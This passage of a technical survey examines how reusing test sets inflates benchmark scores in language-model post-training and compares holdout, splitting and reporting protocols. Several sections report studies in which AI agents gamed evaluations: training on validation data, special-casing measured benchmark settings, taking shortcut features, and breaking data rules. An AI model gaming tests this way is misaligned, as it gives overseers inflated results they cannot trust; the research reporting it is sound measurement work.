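Suppose three models score 90 and 10, 60 and 60, and 10 and 90 on two benchmarks. With equal weights, the second model beats the first by 10 points. If only the second benchmark counts, the third model beats both others by at least 30. Each model is the best under some weighting, so all three reveal something about the hidden problems. An ordinary Ladder using the simple average would have displayed the second model's score and ignored the third's.

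Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest possible series of models in which each new model beats all earlier ones by at least a fixed margin under some allowed weighting of the benchmarks. With a single score and a margin of 5 points, the capacity is 21, because a score between 0 and 100 can rise by 5 points at most 20 times after the first model. If users can rank models on any one of six benchmarks at a time, the capacity is 121. If they can combine the six in any proportions, the paper's general upper limit on the capacity is 21⁶, or about 86 million.

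The capacity over all weightings can grow exponentially with the number of benchmarks. For a fixed accuracy and chance of failure, this changes how large a test must be to support k submissions:

- With a fixed number of benchmarks, the required size grows as log k.
- When the number of benchmarks is itself at least a constant multiple of log k, the required size grows as √k.

The proof shows why the second rate is the same as for answering k arbitrary adaptive queries. It gives each submission scores that make it the best under a particular weighting, with enough margin that sampling luck can't change this. To report the best score, the leaderboard has to reveal how well that submission did, and the analyst can use this number to work out the answer to any query. Tracking only the best therefore no longer helps, because the leaderboard is again answering every query.

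An analyst can still estimate a model's score when the test reveals only which model leads. The analyst can submit a model with an unknown score alongside one with a known score and see which wins. Repeating this with different known scores narrows down the unknown one.

The Frontier Ladder is Allouah and Duchi's extension of the Ladder to several criteria. It keeps a list of noisy score profiles, each with one score per benchmark. For each new submission, it finds the weighting of benchmarks under which the submission most improves on the list. If that improvement passes a noisy threshold, it adds the submission's scores to the list with noise. It answers all requests using only the list. Like Thresholdout, it uses up the test set mainly through comparisons that pass, and frontier capacity limits how many can. The required test size grows roughly with the square root of that capacity, so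 the method is most useful when there are few benchmarks or few allowed weightings.

The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so we can't tell from it whether five or six benchmarks are already too many. A team can avoid the question by choosing one weighted average before the project begins and looking only at that. The problem then reduces to the ordinary Ladder, however many benchmarks go into the average. But the team can't see whether training has improved one skill while weakening another.

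### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi's attack from the previous section shows how much harm the extra feedback can do. It combines thousands of random rules ("routers") for choosing between two real models. The results in that section were for Pareto feedback, which reveals a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had already outdone it. The researchers also ran the attack with scalar feedback, which reveals the overall average only when it sets a new record.

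A "false winner" is a model that ranks first among the real models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The score gap for each trial is the largest difference during the attack between the displayed best score and the best score on held-out questions. The table shows the value that this gap exceeded in one trial in ten.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reused questions | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar | Score gap, Pareto (points) | Score gap, scalar (points) |
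|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93% | 56% | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88% | 76% | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99% | 1% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61% | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| Average | | | 95% | 49% | 8.4 | 4.1 |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, for example, the Pareto attacker's router had an average rank of 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the held-out ones.

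The attackers received very different amounts of feedback. On HELM Lite, the Pareto attacker saw the scores of about 13,000 routers per trial, while the scalar attacker almost never saw a new record. On the other three benchmarks, the scalar attacker saw about two records per trial. Its false winners there probably come more from the winner's curse than from the majority vote, because a vote over two routers combines little information.

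The scalar rule in these attacks accepted any new record, however small, so it was a Ladder without a step size. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of at least 0.5 points cut the rate of false winners under scalar feedback from 56% to 8%. Under Pareto feedback, where a router needed that margin under only one weighting, the rate fell from 93% to 67%. Larger margins reduced both rates further, but very large ones also hid real improvements, which made the displayed scores less accurate.

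A developer who sees a separate training curve for each benchmark receives at least as much information as the Pareto attacker. But the attacker submitted thousands of routers, nearly all of them random, while ordinary developers make fewer submissions and choose changes they expect to help.

Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness arises in ordinary development. To find out, researchers would have to record which comparisons influenced each later model, then check whether the resulting gains persist on new problems. Earlier studies that found little harm from reusing a test set mostly concerned leaderboards with one overall score, so their results may not hold for developers who track many scores at once.

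## Why have many heavily reused benchmarks stayed informative?

By 2019, researchers had spent nearly ten years tuning image-recognition models on the same test images from CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). The worst-case theory allows for severe overfitting after so much reuse. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured how much had occurred, using new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet that were built by following the original procedures as closely as possible.

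Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table shows some of the models.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test (%) | New test (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
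| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

The best models tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests, and the ranking hardly changed. On average, each point of improvement on the original test corresponded to 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on the new ImageNet test. If tuning on the test had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning.

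Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. ImageNet's creators had asked online workers which photographs matched each category, and the researchers did the same. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they chose images that nearly all the workers had selected, but 11.8 points lower when they matched the original selection rates. A small change in how people pick images can therefore move scores by about 14 points.

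A harder test can also produce a slope above 1, because it spreads out the scores of models that were close to 100% on the old one. Recht and colleagues found that the scores fitted a straight line better after they converted each accuracy to a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. On this scale, the best CIFAR-10 model leads random features by 1.08 on both tests, which is what we would expect if the new test were uniformly harder and tuning had done no damage. On ImageNet, if the best model's z-score had dropped by as much as AlexNet's, it would have scored 73.7%, 1.5 points more than it did, so there may have been a little overfitting.

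The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out tuning having inflated every model's score by the same amount. They would need new images from exactly the same source to distinguish such inflation from a change in difficulty.

### Evidence from 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions largely avoid this problem because the organisers usually split one test set at random. The public part provides scores during the contest, and the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

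The largest of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test examples. With that many submissions, the majority-vote attack could inflate a random score by about 8 points on a yes-or-no test of the same size. In the real competition, public and private scores were nearly identical. Among the top tenth of submissions, the gap reached about 1 point in two of the four largest competitions, and in one of those two the private scores were higher.

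Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. One didn't split its data randomly, and another had about 4,000 test recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of 90, 100 or 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these five as evidence of adaptive overfitting, partly because small sets give noisy scores and the gap shrank among the best submissions. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Their interpretation is reasonable for a study of typical competitions, but AIME has 30 problems, which makes it more like these five competitions than the other 29.

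Even when most scores hold up, the public leader may not be the best entrant. In a Higgs boson detection contest with nearly 2,000 participants, the leader on the public data finished eighth on the private data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that this team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

Some small tests have also been used far more for their size than the tests in these competitions. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. That is 100 scores per task, compared with one score for every seven examples in the largest accuracy competition on Kaggle. The ARC Prize organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

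### Similar models make similar errors

One explanation for why these benchmarks stayed informative is that researchers test similar models on them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

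The usual union bound ignores the overlap between models' errors. If one model's score is accurate, a second model that succeeds and fails on nearly the same images is unlikely to have a very inaccurate score. For models fixed in advance, the usual bound allows about 257,000 models to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with every score within 1 percentage point of the truth, and accounting for similarity allows about four times as many. Similarity can also provably help when developers choose models adaptively, provided that the models they might try are similar enough.

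Checkpoints from one RLVR run should be very similar too, but similarity doesn't remove decoding noise or make up for a very small test. Suppose two equally good models take a test of n problems, and on a fraction q of them one model is right and the other is wrong. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √(q/n).

| Test size, n | Independent errors, q = 0.38 (points) | Similar models, q = 0.15 (points) |
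|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 11.3 | 7.1 |

On a 30-problem exam, chance differences between similar models are still larger than most of the gains that RLVR papers report.

### Many possible answers make guessing harder

An analyst who learns that an answer is wrong knows the right one if the test is yes-or-no, but still has 999 possibilities on ImageNet. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that having more possible answers makes overfitting much slower when the analyst has no prior knowledge. With k submissions, n questions and m equally likely answers, the largest possible score inflation is of order √(k/(mn)) when k is below about n/m, ignoring logarithms. For a yes-or-no test it is of order √(k/n), so the same inflation takes at least about m times as many submissions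 when there are m answers.

Having many categories protects a test set less when the attacker has prior knowledge. If a good model narrows an image down to two likely categories, the attacker only has to choose between those two, as in a binary task. Feldman and colleagues used an existing model's predictions this way on ImageNet, but their best attack inflated the score by only about 3 points with 5,000 submissions.

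AIME's 1,000 possible answers also make guessing hard, but they give almost no protection against picking a lucky checkpoint. A team tuning an RLVR model chooses among models that can already solve some of the problems, and the choice depends only on whether each model gets each problem right. The formula for selection bias depends on the noise in those results, not on how many wrong answers were possible. AIME's answer format also doesn't stop Allouah and Duchi's attack, which combines real models.

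### Ordinary analysts use only part of what they learn

The worst-case analyst remembers every score and combines them perfectly. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) studies more limited analysts. It models an analyst's knowledge as a state that changes with each answer and determines the next query. The limits it considers include recency bias, in which old answers gradually lose influence, and anchoring, in which new answers do little to change an established view.

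The stronger these limits are, the closer the guarantee comes to the one for queries fixed in advance. The model also covers gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, in various settings. This may help explain why gradient descent overfits less than one would expect from its many adaptive steps.

A researcher who tries a learning rate, sees the AIME score rise and moves on may behave like one of these analysts, but a script that uses every past score to choose its next experiment may not. Forgetting also doesn't help when someone picks the best checkpoint from a log, because that compares all the earlier scores at once. This explanation therefore becomes less reassuring as teams automate their tuning.

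### Successful methods have short descriptions

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, estimate overfitting from how long a description of the final model must be. The description is written for an imagined expert who has been asleep since the test set was created. The expert knows everything the field knew at that time, so the description need only include what is new.

A description of b bits can single out at most 2^b models, so the counting argument behind the Ladder and the one-bit rule applies here too. With a chance of failure β, the score is within

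√((b ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / (2n))

of the model's score on fresh data. How many scores the team looked at doesn't matter, as long as the final description is short.

An RLVR team might choose among four learning rates, three batch sizes, two clipping limits and 20 checkpoints. That makes 480 configurations, so identifying one takes only about 9 bits. The table gives the score's guaranteed margin of error, in points either way, with a 5% chance that the guarantee fails.

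| Problems | One configuration, fixed in advance | Any of 480 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 41 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Choosing among 480 configurations makes the interval about 1.6 times as wide at every test size. The result is still useful with 5,000 problems, but with 30 the guarantee was weak even before this widening.

The expected inflation is smaller than these worst-case figures, and it also falls as the test set grows. If all 480 configurations were equally good and the team ran each one once on AIME 2024, with the 4.8-point decoding noise measured for R1-Distill-1.5B, the best score would be about 14.5 points too high. On 5,000 similar problems, it would be about 1.1 points too high.

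Nine bits is also an underestimate if the list of configurations depends on the test. Suppose a training method became popular in 2025 because it scored well on AIME 2024, and all 480 configurations use it. An expert who knew nothing published after the exam was written wouldn't know the method, so the count must also include the bits needed to describe it.

### Research agents with a 32-token limit

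Bertran and colleagues tested the short-description idea with AI agents, which have an advantage over human researchers: a new agent knows nothing about an earlier agent's experiments unless someone tells it. They used three Claude Opus agents on each of eight datasets, covering tasks such as image recognition, language modelling and predicting income from census data:

1. An explorer trains models and sees each one's validation score. It runs for up to several hundred rounds.
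2. Whenever the explorer reaches a new best score, a compressor describes the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
3. A reproducer receives the description and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. It trains one model from the description.

If the explorer's lead came from quirks of the validation set, the reproducer shouldn't be able to match it. With a 32-token description, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were all on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Reproducers with no description did only about as well as the explorer's first model, so the descriptions conveyed something useful. In one language-modelling run, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply with 8.

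The 5% margin is relative and fairly generous. For a model with 94% accuracy, it allows a drop of 4.7 points, which is more than many of the improvements teams hope to detect. The formal guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, counting every possible 32-token text gives an interval of about 20 points on either side. Bertran and colleagues note that this is too pessimistic, since most such texts are nonsense. The stronger evidence is that the explorer's scores on a separate holdout it never saw closely followed its validation scores on all eight datasets.

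In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model was the best so far. Over three runs per dataset, it did at least as well on the holdout as an explorer that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that useful changes were large enough to detect without exact scores. That may be true early in an RLVR project, when a bad learning rate can ruin a run, but is less likely later, when the options differ by a point or two.

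The team then tried to make the agents overfit. It told them to maximize the validation score by any means and let them see the validation examples. On five datasets, it also cut the validation set to as few as 200 examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score in relative terms. The agents had trained on the validation data. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match any of these 38 inflated scores, though they also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

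This second set of results can't isolate the effect of small tests, because the instructions and the access to examples also changed. In the main experiments, agents saw only scores or single bits, and every validation set had at least 5,000 items. Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, which chose prompts by score alone, are closer to an RLVR team's situation, and their final scores were far too high when selection used only 16 questions. So a small test can seriously overstate performance even when descriptions are short and feedback is limited to scores.

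### Does automated tuning change the picture?

Agents can now do post-training themselves. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) describes PostTrainBench (Rank and colleagues, 2026) as a task in which agents tune a base model on a benchmark. This is the closest of the recent agent tasks to RLVR tuning, but the most useful evidence comes from studies that also score the results on data hidden from the agents.

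*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an encouraging case, a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of a research agent. The system runs each new version on a set of tasks and keeps it if its average score on private data is the best so far. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average from 0.703 to 0.778.

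The agent being rewritten never saw the private scores, but the system used them to choose among versions, so the private data served as a validation set. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested three versions on four other benchmarks. The version accepted at step 47 and the final one, from step 85, both beat the original on all four. The final version also matched or beat an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

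Later gains were less consistent. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, even though the final one had the higher selection score. Some of the last improvements may have been luck, or they may have helped on some kinds of task at the expense of others. Srikanth and colleagues favour the second explanation, but three runs per task on those two benchmarks are too few to tell which is right.

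Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found more failures when an automated search optimized programs for a few known test settings. Three leading language models rewrote programs for graphics processors, and the search kept each version that ran faster on the measured settings. Gallego then timed the winner on a setting the search had never measured. Of 53 programs that were at least 5% faster on the measured settings, 16 missed that 5% threshold on the hidden one.

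Gallego traced nine of the 16 failures to programs that treated the measured settings as special cases. Two others gave wrong results on the hidden setting, three relied on patterns in the measured data, and two had little room to improve. In one case, the program ran eight times as fast as the original on the measured settings but 10% slower on the hidden one. Choosing programs by their measured speed was enough to produce ones that gamed the test, even though nobody had asked the models to do so.

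The hidden settings deliberately differed from the measured ones, so this test is harsher than a fresh sample from the same source would be. But three task descriptions accidentally revealed the hidden setting, and four winning programs included special handling for it, which made the test too easy for them. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, the special handling disappeared.

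Agents may take such shortcuts less often when the dataset is larger. Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents prediction tasks with a shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. The agents took it in about 57% of runs. The rate was 71% with 100 examples, 53% with 10,000 and 48% with 100,000, although it didn't fall with more data on one of the three types of task. Adding a warning against shortcuts to the instructions lowered the overall rate by only 6 percentage points.

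A hidden test doesn't catch every problem. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored it on a million flights that the agents never saw. Ten of the 312 runs in the main set broke the task's rules about data. These ten included the seven runs with the highest scores on the hidden flights, because some had gained an advantage from extra labelled data from the same year. The researchers found the violations by inspecting the code.

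They also scored the programs on flights from the following year, and only a third of the improvement remained. Overfitting to the evaluation data can't explain this, because the full improvement had appeared on hidden flights from the original year. The agents had found patterns that were real but specific to that year. A model tuned for one year's AIME could likewise improve on unused problems of the same kind but improve less on the next exam.

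An agent that tunes a reasoning model on AIME has few of the protections in the reassuring studies. The test has 30 problems instead of thousands, and the agent can keep a complete record of its scores. The problems and answers are also public, so an agent with internet access could look them up. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' overfitting experiment could similarly look at the validation examples.

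## Which protocol suits a post-training project?

Suppose a team has 1,000 private problems that no model has seen. It wants to compare three reinforcement learning methods, with eight settings of each and 20 checkpoints per run. Scoring every checkpoint takes 3 × 8 × 20 = 480 evaluations. The team will publish one model and one score.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% guarantee for each way of using the problems. If the published model could be any of N models, and n problems score it, the half-width of the interval is

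√(ln(2N/0.05) / (2n)).

| Protocol | Problems behind the published score | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Score one model, fixed in advance, once | 1,000 | 4.3 |
| Score 480 models, all fixed in advance | 1,000 | 7.0 |
| One-bit rule, seventh improvement | 1,000 | 13.4 |
| Tune on half, then score one model once on the other half | 500 | 6.1 |

The last row is the simple split. The team can look at every score on the tuning half, change its plans as often as it likes and even inspect the problems. None of this affects the guarantee, because the team doesn't use the other half until it has chosen its model. Halving the number of problems makes the interval √2 times as wide as in the first row.

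The one-bit rule, which reveals only whether a model beat the best so far, gives a much looser guarantee here. Seven improvements could fall among 480 evaluations in about 16 trillion ways, and the guarantee has to cover them all. Bertran and colleagues' formula gives a half-width of 5.3 points at the first improvement and 7.7 at the second. To match the split's half-width at the seventh, the team would need about 4,900 problems. Seven improvements may also be too few. If all 480 models were equally good and their scores independent, they would still set nearly seven records on average by chance, and the rule stops once it reaches its limit.

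The protocol in the second row is a reasonable choice for a team that will run the whole grid without changing it. It uses all 1,000 problems for selection, and its interval is only 0.9 points wider than the split's. But if the team adds a ninth setting after a disappointing result, the interval's guarantee no longer applies.

### Where to split

A larger test half gives a narrower interval but leaves fewer problems for choosing the model. The next table shows both effects, assuming that the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and that any two models get different results on 15% of problems. The last column shows how far, on average, the chosen model falls short of the best of the 480.

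| Tuning problems | Test problems | Half-width (points) | Expected shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 500 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| 800 | 200 | 9.6 | 0.6 |

Choosing on all 1,000 problems would still leave a shortfall of 0.5 points, so an even split lowers real performance by about 0.4 points. That is a small loss in exchange for a score free of selection bias.

Some teams already split their data this way. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) uses 30% of its test set to pick a checkpoint and reports the score on the other 70%. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compares six checkpoints, including the starting model, on 150 development problems and fixes its choice before testing on another 945.

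### When a reusable holdout pays

The split works well because the team makes only one claim. If the team published a series of models, each influenced by the last result, it would need fresh problems for every claim. Dividing 1,000 problems among 50 claims leaves 20 for each, with a half-width of 44 points. The one-bit rule, with 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, gives a half-width of 10.5 points on the same 1,000 problems, but it certifies only the models that set a new record.

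A team can combine the two approaches by tuning freely on 500 problems and submitting only its release candidates to the other 500 under the one-bit rule. With ten candidates and at most five improvements, the half-width is 10.1 points, compared with 24.5 if the team used 50 fresh problems for each candidate. The combination is most attractive when problems are expensive, such as when an expert has to write each one. These figures assume one overall score. If the team wants to track the best model under many weightings of several benchmarks, the penalty for reuse is larger, as Allouah and Duchi showed.

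In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) compared sample splitting with holdouts that add noise to every answer. They improved the worst-case bounds for those holdouts, but the new bounds beat splitting only when both the dataset and the number of adaptive rounds were large.

Their alternative, Guess and Check, relies on how much the analyst actually overfits:

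1. Divide the data into a guess set and a holdout.
2. For each query, use the guess set to propose an answer and a half-width. Any method can make the proposal.
3. Compare the proposal with the holdout. If the two answers are close enough for the proposed interval to be valid, release the proposal.
4. Otherwise, release a rounded holdout answer. Each such failure makes later checks stricter, because it reveals something about the holdout.

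In a simulation with up to 40,000 queries, some designed to cause overfitting, Guess and Check beat the simpler baselines once the dataset had about 2,000 points. It answered roughly 100 times as many queries as the best worst-case bound for noisy answers guaranteed.

Guess and Check would not help the team with 480 evaluations and one claim, because it is designed to give a valid answer to every query and this team needs only one. With 500 problems in the holdout and Hoeffding's inequality for the check, the narrowest interval it could certify at the 480th query would be about 13 points, even if every earlier guess had passed.

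### Why typical errors are smaller

The half-widths in these tables are worst-case guarantees, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the measured variance. A model with 60% accuracy on 500 problems has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the usual normal approximation gives a half-width of about 4.3 points instead of 6.1.

The formula for many models also ignores how similar their errors are. If the 480 models were equally good and any two differed on 15% of the problems, the best score on 1,000 problems would be about 2.6 points too high on average, well below the formula's guaranteed limit of 7.0. The one-bit bound is even looser. On five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues found gaps of 0.0 to 1.9 points between validation and holdout scores, while their tightest intervals had half-widths of about 0.6 to 2.5 points.

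A team could therefore tune on all 1,000 problems and subtract an estimate of the bias. But that estimate depends on how similar the models are and how much the team adapted, and the split doesn't need one.

### Comparing the finalists

The team probably also wants to know which of its three methods is best. It can use the tuning half to choose the best model from each method, then score all three models on the test half. A guarantee that covers all three scores together, instead of just one, increases the half-width only from 6.1 to 6.9 points.

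Comparing the models problem by problem is more informative. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting the average difference with its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences on individual problems and n is the number of problems. The parameter-free Ladder uses the same standard error.

The next table shows the effect of pairing for two models with about 60% accuracy on the 500 test problems. It assumes that the models differ on 15% of problems when each answers once, and that problem-sampling noise in the difference is half as large as decoding noise. The noise ratio is cautious given Wang's results on MATH-500.

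| Comparison | 95% half-width for the difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Separate standard errors, one answer per problem | 6.1 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 3.4 |
| Paired, 16 answers per problem | 1.7 |

These intervals use the normal approximation, so they are not worst-case guarantees. They are reasonable here because the team fixed the models before looking at the test half. Applying the same formula to the winner's score on the tuning half would give a narrow interval centred on an inflated score.

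On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang calculates that two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging. With both, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

Comparing three finalists in pairs takes three tests, so the team should allow for three chances of a false result. Dividing the 5% error rate among the tests widens the paired interval from 3.4 to 4.1 points. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's method to any number of language models by using a single statistical model of all the scores. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, reanalysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for multiple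 tests.

To claim that one method is better than another, the team also needs several training seeds for each.

### SIREN: reporting a tuning procedure

A single split uses each problem either for choosing or for testing. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN that splits the evaluation problems repeatedly, so the same problem can serve each purpose in different splits. They developed it for searches over prompts and programs, but the candidates could be checkpoints. It works as follows:

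1. Finish tuning, keep a shortlist of candidates, and freeze it.
2. Take a separate pool of evaluation problems that the tuning never used, and divide it at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Measure each candidate's accuracy S_k on the scoring part. Give candidate k a weight proportional to exp(S_k/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.
4. Measure every candidate's accuracy on the held-out part, and average these accuracies using the weights from step 3.
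5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.
6. Estimate how much each problem affects the final number, both through the held-out scores and by changing the weights. Multiply these effects, after subtracting their mean, by random draws from a normal distribution and add them up. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the result would vary with a different set of problems. This is the bootstrap, and it doesn't require any retuning.

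Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using 11 open models, two prompt-search methods and four search budgets. Counting the two subjects separately, this makes 176 combinations. The table compares SIREN with three simpler ways of reporting a score. "Correct verdicts" counts how often each reporting method was right about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

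| Reporting method | Average error against SIREN's target (points) | Correct verdicts | Average error against the method's own target (points) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the whole pool | 1.85 | 109 | 0.22 | 165 |
| Choose on one part, score on the other | 1.67 | 121 | 1.28 | 126 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 1.30 | 135 | 0.56 | 148 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 167 | 0.24 | 165 |

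SIREN looks far better in the left half of the table because every method there is judged against SIREN's target, the performance of a rule that picks a candidate at random using the weights. The other methods report the score of a single winner. When each method is compared with its own target, taking the highest score does as well as SIREN.

Neither half of the table tests the scores on new questions. Zhang and colleagues computed the targets from the same table of answers that the methods used, so the errors exclude variation due to which questions were in the pool. This favours methods that use the whole pool, so the small error for the highest score is not evidence that taking it is safe. In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 problems, the highest score was 4.3 points too high on average, and the usual 95% interval around it contained the true value only 49% of the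 time, compared with 94% for SIREN's interval.

At the main experiments' temperature of 1, SIREN's target can be far from the accuracy of the best candidate. With accuracy measured on a scale from 0 to 1, a candidate that scores 60% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 50%. If a shortlist has one candidate at 60% and nine at 50%, SIREN's target is 51.1%, close to the plain average, while a team that publishes its best model wants to know that model's accuracy, which is 60%.

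A lower temperature would put more weight on the top candidate, but SIREN's theory requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the weights with a strict choice of the top candidate, coverage of the 95% intervals fell to 89.8% when candidates were nearly tied.

The theory also treats the shortlist as fixed, so it doesn't cover how the result would vary if the team repeated the search. Zhang and colleagues repeated one search ten times on law questions. One run's weighted rule scored 0.5 points below the average score of the models that the repeated searches returned, but the 95% interval for this difference was −3.0 to +1.9, too wide to show that the true difference is less than a point.

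A team using SIREN must still split its 1,000 problems, because the evaluation pool must be separate from the tuning problems. SIREN suits a team that wants to report how well its procedure performs, for example at several tuning budgets. A team that will publish one checkpoint can measure that checkpoint's performance more directly by scoring it once on the test half.

### Cheaper measures

Many teams don't have 1,000 private problems. Several cheaper measures help, but each one addresses only part of the problem.

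| Measure | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Validation problems from the training corpus | Choosing checkpoints on the test | Validation may favour the wrong model if the test differs |
| A checkpoint step fixed beforehand | Luck in choosing among checkpoints | Selection among methods and settings |
| Equal tuning budgets | An unfair advantage for the new method | Inflation of every method's score |
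| Publishing all scores and the number of evaluations | Readers' inability to estimate the bias | The bias itself |
| Newly written or generated problems | Contamination and past selection | Later reuse, and problems that resemble each other |
| A final test run by someone else | Unrecorded looks at the test | Errors in the test's design |

Taking validation problems from the training corpus, as Liu and colleagues did, is probably the easiest improvement.

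Fixing the checkpoint step takes no extra work and reduces the example project from 480 candidates to 24. If the candidates are equally good and as similar to each other as before, the expected bias on 1,000 problems falls from 2.6 to 1.7 points. The team must choose one step for all methods before seeing any test scores, because the ranking of closely matched methods can depend on the step, as in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*.

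An equal tuning budget requires more than trying the same number of settings for each method. In one comparison in *Is it RL or Data?*, both methods trained on the same 73 problems, but GRPO sampled 19,200 solutions and the baseline 14,016, a difference the paper discloses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends stating the budget explicitly, such as 30 validation runs for every algorithm, followed by a final test with fixed settings.

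A team can also report how performance depends on the number of evaluations used for tuning. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried 60 configurations of a method that trains agents from recorded data, then simulated searches of different lengths. The expected success rate was 80% after 35 evaluations and 84% after 200. Readers who can't run the full search can see from such a curve what performance to expect.

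Publishing every checkpoint's score lets readers see whether the winner stood out or just had the luckiest of several similar scores. A team that has already chosen its checkpoint on the test set can also estimate how much this inflated its score. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) divided its 100 test prompts in half 200 times, each time choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. The average held-out score was within 0.3 points of the published one, so choosing the checkpoint had inflated the score only a little. This check can't detect bias from earlier decisions that used all 100 prompts.

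Generated problems are easy to produce, but variants of one template are not independent. If 1,000 problems come from 100 templates and a model always solves either all ten variants or none, they give only as much information as 100 independent problems, and the half-width of the confidence interval for one fixed model grows from 4.3 to 13.6 points. Miller gives a formula for standard errors that accounts for groups of related problems. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one.

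An outside tester can limit the team to one look if the tester counts submissions. Separating testing from tuning is also useful when an AI agent does the tuning. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests how well agents improve training data, gives them feedback during the search but hides the final evaluations.

### A reporting checklist

A paper on a post-training method should state:

- which problems influenced any choice, including the choice of training data, reward and decoding settings;
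- how many methods, settings, checkpoints and seeds the team scored on those problems, including abandoned ones;
- the rule for choosing the checkpoint, and whether the team fixed it before seeing the scores;
- the tuning budget for each method, in runs and in sampled solutions;
- when the team first used the final test, how many models it scored there, and whether it changed anything afterwards;
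- the number of test problems, any groups of related problems, and the number of answers per problem;
- the average paired difference from the baseline, with its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' scores;
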